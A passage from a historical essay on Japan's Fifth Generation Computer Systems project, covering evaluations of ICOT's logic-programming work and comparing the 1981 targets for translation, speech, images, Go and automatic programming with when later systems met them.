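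Besides speed, there were two other obstacles. KL1 was the only high-level language on the machines, so users couldn't run existing software, and PIMOS was unlike the operating systems they knew. KLIC removed both obstacles. ICOT's page on *KLIC version 1* describes it as a way to run programs that had been efficient only on special hardware.

In 2016, Ueda's laboratory revived KLIC on inexpensive modern processors. A single core ran ten times as fast as ten cores had twenty years earlier, a gain of about a hundred times per core. The committee was right that processing would get faster, and eventually right that this would require many processors. For most of the 1990s, though, buyers could get the extra speed by waiting for the next ordinary chip, without rewriting their programs for a parallel machine.

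### Judging the result

The most favourable evaluations date from June 1992, when ICOT held a workshop on the project's results. Uchida and Fuchi explain in *Preface* that they asked for presentations from foreign researchers who had already collaborated with ICOT. These researchers knew the work well but were not neutral.

The German logician Wolfgang Bibel was the most enthusiastic. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), he called the project an "outstanding success" because it had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. He disclosed that he had discussed this vision with Fuchi in 1979, given an invited lecture at the 1981 conference and spent two weeks at ICOT in 1990. His praise is fair to PIMOS and KL1 as engineering, but it is less convincing as a verdict on logic, since ICOT had made the framework work in parallel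 by removing Prolog's search.

Treleaven, another invited lecturer from 1981, also judged the project a major success, largely for its wider influence. He answered the complaint that ICOT had relied on logic alone by saying there had been no alternative at the time, with neural networks still "a good seven years away". But the committee's own candidates in 1981 had included an improved conventional processor and machines for functional languages such as Lisp, either of which would have been a real alternative as a basis for the hardware.

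The American computer scientist Carl Hewitt objected to using logic programming as the foundation. He had designed Planner, an earlier language that combined logic with procedures, and favoured a rival approach to concurrency based on passing messages. *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) describes ICOT as having tried to "go all the way" with logic programming. Hewitt (2009), in *Inconsistency Robustness for Logic Programs*, argues that this cannot work in general because logic can describe many useful programs but not all computation. When two messages reach a computer at nearly the same time, something has to decide which to handle first, and no set of facts and rules implies the answer.

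KL1 illustrates his point. When two guards can both succeed, which rule the computer keeps may depend on which message arrives first. KL1 could run an operating system because it allowed such choices, which are not inferences. This is a serious objection to logic as a complete theory of computing, but it matters less for KL1 as a tool, because programmers can use a language productively even if logic does not account for everything it does.

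Ueda's *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018) describes logic programming as a "working hypothesis" that guided the design of KL1, a more modest claim than Bibel's. His lecture of the same year traces later languages back to this work, including some for writing constraint solvers and for coordinating large scientific computations. Ian Foster, who works on one of these languages, Swift, wrote to him that it was really concurrent logic programming "in another guise". Foster's testimony is firsthand, but it concerns the ideas in KL1, not the machines. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* similarly counts parallel databases, theorem proving and expertise in computer architecture among the project's successes.

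Ueda thinks it is still too early, after 25 years, to judge the project's academic ideas, and practically impossible to compare the project with what Japan might have done instead. He quotes the colleague who invited him to give the lecture, a computer scientist born in 1981. The colleague had grown up believing the Fifth Generation project was a great failure, and changed his mind after hearing Ueda speak about it at an earlier conference.

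## Speech, images, translation and Go: what was forecast and what happened

Moto-oka's committee wanted the inference machine to be part of a larger system that could hold a conversation. It set numerical targets for that system too, most of which were unrelated to speed.

### The conversation imagined in 1981

An example illustrates the steps of a conversation in JIPDEC's 1981 report. Suppose an engineer who has been discussing pump 4 asks aloud, "Has anyone inspected it?" The interface turns the sound into words and the words into a tree that marks the subject, verb and object. It uses the earlier conversation to work out that "it" means pump 4. The engineer hasn't said how recent the inspection must be, so the problem-solving part supplies this from its knowledge of pumps, perhaps with a rule that they need inspection every year. It then searches the records and infers that pump 4 is overdue.

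The full answer would contain the date, the rule and every step of the reasoning, so the system cuts what the engineer already knows from its spoken answer. The committee even expected to need a function to add some "vagueness and incompleteness" to the computer's answers.

Each step depends on the one before it. If five steps each succeeded 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the whole exchange would succeed only 59 per cent of the time. The committee hoped that knowledge would make up for some of the errors. Its speech typewriter, for example, was supposed to use the meaning of a sentence to correct words it had recognized incorrectly.

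The committee set interim and final targets for each use:

| Use | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5,000 words, as an aid to translators | Several languages, 100,000 words, 90% accuracy, at most 30% of the cost of human translation |
| Question answering | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, in various professional fields |
| Speech typing | Simple sentences, hundreds to thousands of words | 10,000 words, with analysis of meaning and automatic correction |
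| Spoken dialogue | Several thousand words | 10,000 words, in natural conversation |
| Speaker identification | 50–60 people | Several hundred people |
| Stored images | 10,000, at about half the final speed | 100,000, retrieved in 100 milliseconds on average |
| Go | Amateur 10-kyu | Amateur 1-dan |
| Automatic programming | Programs for particular fields | Large programs such as compilers and database systems, with design advice in plain language |

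Go players count kyu grades down to 1 and then dan grades up from 1, so a 1-dan amateur is a strong club player. The committee's ideal for programming, which went beyond the target in the table, was a computer that would write and run a program directly from requirements in plain language.

Several targets are impossible to judge as worded. "90% accurate" could refer to words, sentences or whole documents, and the difficulty depends on the text. Canada's METEO system, for example, had been translating weather bulletins since 1977, and people had to correct only a small share of its sentences. The cost target is more informative. Having translators redo a tenth of the text at full price would use up a third of the permitted cost. The rest would have to cover the machine and someone to check the whole translation for mistakes.

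### How ICOT narrowed the plan

ICOT kept the targets for inference and dropped most of the targets for applications. In the 1981 report, the committee wrote that it wanted to amend the final targets during the intermediate stage if necessary, but the narrowing seems to have begun earlier and been gradual.

In Creative Computing (1984), ICOT's research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said the project's purpose was to develop basic technology. He thought it unrealistic to expect the expert systems mentioned in Feigenbaum's book, which would manage energy or improve the catches of fishing fleets. Two years later, The Christian Science Monitor's *A byte closer to 'thinking' computer* reported that his immediate goal was a parallel inference machine. The project had earlier been expected to deliver translation itself, but Fuchi's *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987) presented it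 as a source of basic technologies that others might use in future systems, including translation.

Gaines wrote in *Sixth Generation Computing* that ICOT's work involved "no direct research on artificial intelligence or human-computer interaction". This is fair for speech and images but too strong overall, because ICOT had a substantial group working on language.

By the end of the project, the account of the original plan had also changed. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reproduces a history by Koichi Furukawa, who had belonged to Moto-oka's task group and led the design of KL1. Furukawa says the committee's proposed goals were a set of hardware and software technologies and a thousand-processor prototype that would reach the target inference speed. He leaves out speech, images and translation, although the 1981 report had set targets for each.

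Other Japanese projects worked on much of what ICOT left out. MITI had already funded a pattern recognition project in the 1970s. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University, a member of Moto-oka's main committee, led a government project on translation between Japanese and English, and Nagao (1984) describes its design. In 1986 a government-backed fund and eight electronics companies set up an institute to compile electronic dictionaries. Toshio Yokoi, who had moved from ICOT, led it. That same year, the research company ATR began a seven-year project on automatic telephone interpretation.

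This division of labour and a limited budget were probably among the reasons for the narrowing. Furukawa puts the budget for the first three years at about ¥8 billion, for a plan that had started with 26 research themes. Logic programming also suited some themes better than others. Fuchi considered it extremely well suited to language, where a grammar is already a set of rules, but nobody had comparable rules for recognising a voice or a photograph.

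### ICOT's own applications

*International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations* (1992) lists 20 programs that ICOT showed at its June conference, besides the parallel computers and their system software. Seven were for designing or testing electronic circuits, three dealt with language and two analysed proteins, but none was for speech, images or translation.

ICOT's best-known early language program was DUALS, which read short Japanese texts and answered questions about them. ICOT's researchers wrote it in CIL, a logic language designed for incomplete descriptions. From "She gave it to him," a program can work out that something was given, but not who gave what to whom. A CIL program can carry out the gap-filling step of the 1981 conversation by storing the event with those details blank, filling them in from later sentences, and rejecting any choice that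 breaks a rule.

The three language programs in the 1992 demonstrations covered other steps. Laputa analysed sentences using several parallel processes, Dulcinea generated text that argued for a position, and a third program analysed the structure of a discourse. ICOT had therefore built experimental versions of several parts of the conversation, but no system that could carry out the whole conversation, from speech to spoken reply.

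HELIC-II, a legal reasoning program, came closer to the committee's idea of an expert consultant. It worked on Japanese criminal law, whose statutes use terms such as "negligence" without fully defining them. One part compared a new case with precedents to decide which legal terms might apply, and another applied the statutes to the result. In one test case, a mother abandons her baby in winter. A driver picks the baby up, has an accident, wrongly believes the baby is dead and leaves him in the street, where he freezes to death. The program could construct different arguments about who was responsible for the death. But people had to enter the facts in a formal notation, so the program did not have to interpret ordinary language.

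ICOT and the Electrotechnical Laboratory also developed a Go program called Go Generation. It helped researchers test ways of dividing an irregular problem among processors, but it never came near 1-dan. ICOT's automatic programming system, MENDELS ZONE, helped programmers develop concurrent programs from formal specifications rather than plain language.

In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), Feigenbaum and Shrobe concluded that ICOT's applications remained demonstrations that nobody put into use. This was a significant criticism because Feigenbaum had done more than anyone to make the project famous.

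### The argument over failure in 1992

Andrew Pollack reported on the conference in The New York Times on 5 June 1992, under the headline "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". He wrote that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Fuchi replied that the results looked like a failure because outsiders had exaggerated the project's aims from the start.

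Fuchi was partly right. The 1981 report did mention computing "comparable to human brain" as the ultimate result of a series of steps, but it gave no date, so anyone who expected a thinking machine by 1992 was expecting more than the plan promised.

Fuchi's reply does not hold for speech, translation or Go. The 1981 report describes basic application systems that "will be developed", each with its own final target, and schedules those targets for the last stage of the project. The targets came from the project's own plan, which Fuchi had helped to write. His defence fits the programme ICOT ran, but not the plan Moto-oka presented publicly in 1981.

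The project's organisers disagreed about how well it had done. Uchida and Fuchi wrote in August 1992 that they had solved most of the technical problems and completed the prototype. JIPDEC's Yuji Yamadori was more reserved. In the 1993 account that Kahaner reproduces, he wrote that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent".

Foreign evaluators mostly judged ICOT by what it had worked on. Overbeek, in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*, puts the general advancement of logic programming first among its achievements. Treleaven praised the project but acknowledged that some estimates for breakthroughs in speech had been too ambitious. Shapiro (1992) compared the atmosphere at the evaluation workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. Speaker after speaker from what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project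 and urged the officials to extend ICOT's life. Their praise is therefore weak evidence about the original targets, which few of them were trying to assess.

### When the targets were met

Speech typing reached its vocabulary target first, though not at ICOT. In *Automatic Speech Recognition Research at Fujitsu*, Nara, Kimura and Loken-Kim describe a product from around 1991 that recognised up to 12,000 words. It had to be trained on the speaker's voice, and the company's product that worked without such training recognised only 17 words. In 1997 Dragon Systems and IBM began selling dictation programs for personal computers that accepted continuous speech and had vocabularies well above 10,000 words. The programs needed training on the user's voice and made frequent mistakes, but this part of the forecast came true within the 1990s. The committee had also wanted the typewriter to analyse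 meaning and tidy up what people said. That became routine only in the 2020s, when developers combined speech recognition with large language models.

Spoken dialogue took much longer. In the late 1990s, callers could ask MIT's Jupiter system about the weather, using a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. Science & Technology Trends (2002), a Japanese government journal, reported that speech and language interfaces were in use in limited areas, but that using a computer was still less natural than talking to a person. Natural, open-ended conversation can reasonably be dated to 2024, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice mode that replied quickly and that users could interrupt.

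Speaker identification was an easier problem. In 1995 Douglas Reynolds of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory correctly identified the speaker in 99.5 per cent of test recordings from 630 people. On telephone-quality versions of the same recordings, the figure fell to about 61 per cent. The committee's target of several hundred speakers was therefore met under good conditions, and the committee had not required success under worse ones.

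Fetching one of 100,000 catalogued images within 100 milliseconds, as the image target required, was no longer difficult by 1999. A good disk drive then needed about 10 milliseconds to find a file and about 50 more to read a one-megabyte picture. But the committee had called this a system for understanding pictures, which was a harder task. Google's image search opened in 2001 with about 250 million images and relied mainly on the text around them. Searching ordinary photographs by their content became practical around 2015, when Google Photos let people find unlabelled pictures of dogs or beaches.

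Machine translation was free on the web by the end of 1999, through AltaVista's Babel Fish, but it was good only for getting the gist. The quality improved sharply when Google switched to neural networks in 2016. In 2018 Microsoft reported matching human quality on Chinese news, but other researchers then showed that professional translators still preferred the human versions when they read whole documents instead of single sentences. For everyday text between major languages, the committee's combination of accuracy and cost was first credibly achieved in 2016–2018. By 2025 the machine's share of the cost was close to zero, and people paid for checking the output.

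Question-answering systems eventually stopped depending on written rules, which the committee had used to measure them. Digital Equipment's XCON, an expert system, had more than 10,000 rules by the end of the 1980s, but it only configured computer orders. In the first large public comparison of question-answering programs, in 1999, the best programs found the answers to about two-thirds of simple factual questions in a collection of newspaper text. GPT-4, released in 2023, could answer questions across medicine, law and engineering in ordinary language. It met the purpose of the committee's target without a list of 10,000 written rules. It sometimes gave false answers confidently, but the committee had set no limit on errors.

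The Go forecast is the one that can be tested most clearly. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave the program Many Faces of Go a head start of 29 stones and still won, so 1-dan was plainly out of reach in the 1990s. In August 2008 MoGo, given a nine-stone head start, beat the professional Kim MyungWan, which suggests MoGo played at a low dan grade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

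Automatic programming came last. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex could write short functions from English descriptions. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that 16 Claude agents had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel. The committee had used a compiler as one of its examples of a large program. The agents relied heavily on existing tests to find their mistakes, but by then people were routinely getting smaller working programs from plain-language requests.

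### Faster machines or more data

The committee had called slow computers the worst obstacle to artificial intelligence. ICOT partly tested this by building faster ones. Its largest machine had a peak speed thousands of times that of the machines of 1981, yet ICOT's language programs were still experiments. This was not an entirely fair test, because the largest machines arrived only at the end. But researchers had worked on Prolog workstations since 1983 and on a parallel machine since 1988, and their programs' vocabularies were still far smaller than those planned for translation.

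Nagao identified a different difficulty in 1984, writing that language contains more exceptions than expressions that general grammatical rules can handle. A faster computer applies the rules sooner, but someone still has to write out the exceptions. The committee had also listed the labour of preparing data and programs as an obstacle, but ranked it below speed.

Learning from examples removed much of that labour. A statistical translation program uses a large collection of sentences and their translations to estimate how likely words are to correspond, then uses those probabilities to choose a translation for a new sentence. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) built such a system from 28 million Japanese sentences paired with their translations. NICT researcher Eiichiro Sumita attributed the dramatic progress in speech and language partly to such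 collections. In *Speech Translation Technology in MASTAR Project*, he adds that newer systems also collect data while people use them, and learn from it.

Speed was still essential, because learning from so much data takes a lot of calculation. Researchers had known how to train neural networks with several layers since the 1980s. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after training on 1.2 million labelled pictures. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors, and would have been impractical on the computers of 1992.

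Of the four areas, Go best supports the committee's view. The program MoGo chose moves largely by playing thousands of random games to the end and counting the wins, which required great speed but little stored expertise. The physicist Bernd Brügmann had tried random games in 1993, with weak results. Speed alone was not enough, since the 2006 breakthrough came from a better way of choosing which moves to explore. AlphaGo later added learning, first from about 30 million positions in human games and then from games against itself.

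The committee's final target for knowledge bases included learning by induction, in which the computer would derive general rules from particular cases. But the committee expected the results to be rules that an inference machine could use. Treleaven wrote that if one replaced logic with neural networks, the committee's plan would be almost identical to the plan for MITI's next large computing project.

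The hardware would have had to change much more. The committee had wanted to move away from computers built for arithmetic, but the machines that finally met the targets for translation and conversation were extremely fast at arithmetic. They ran neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplication and addition.
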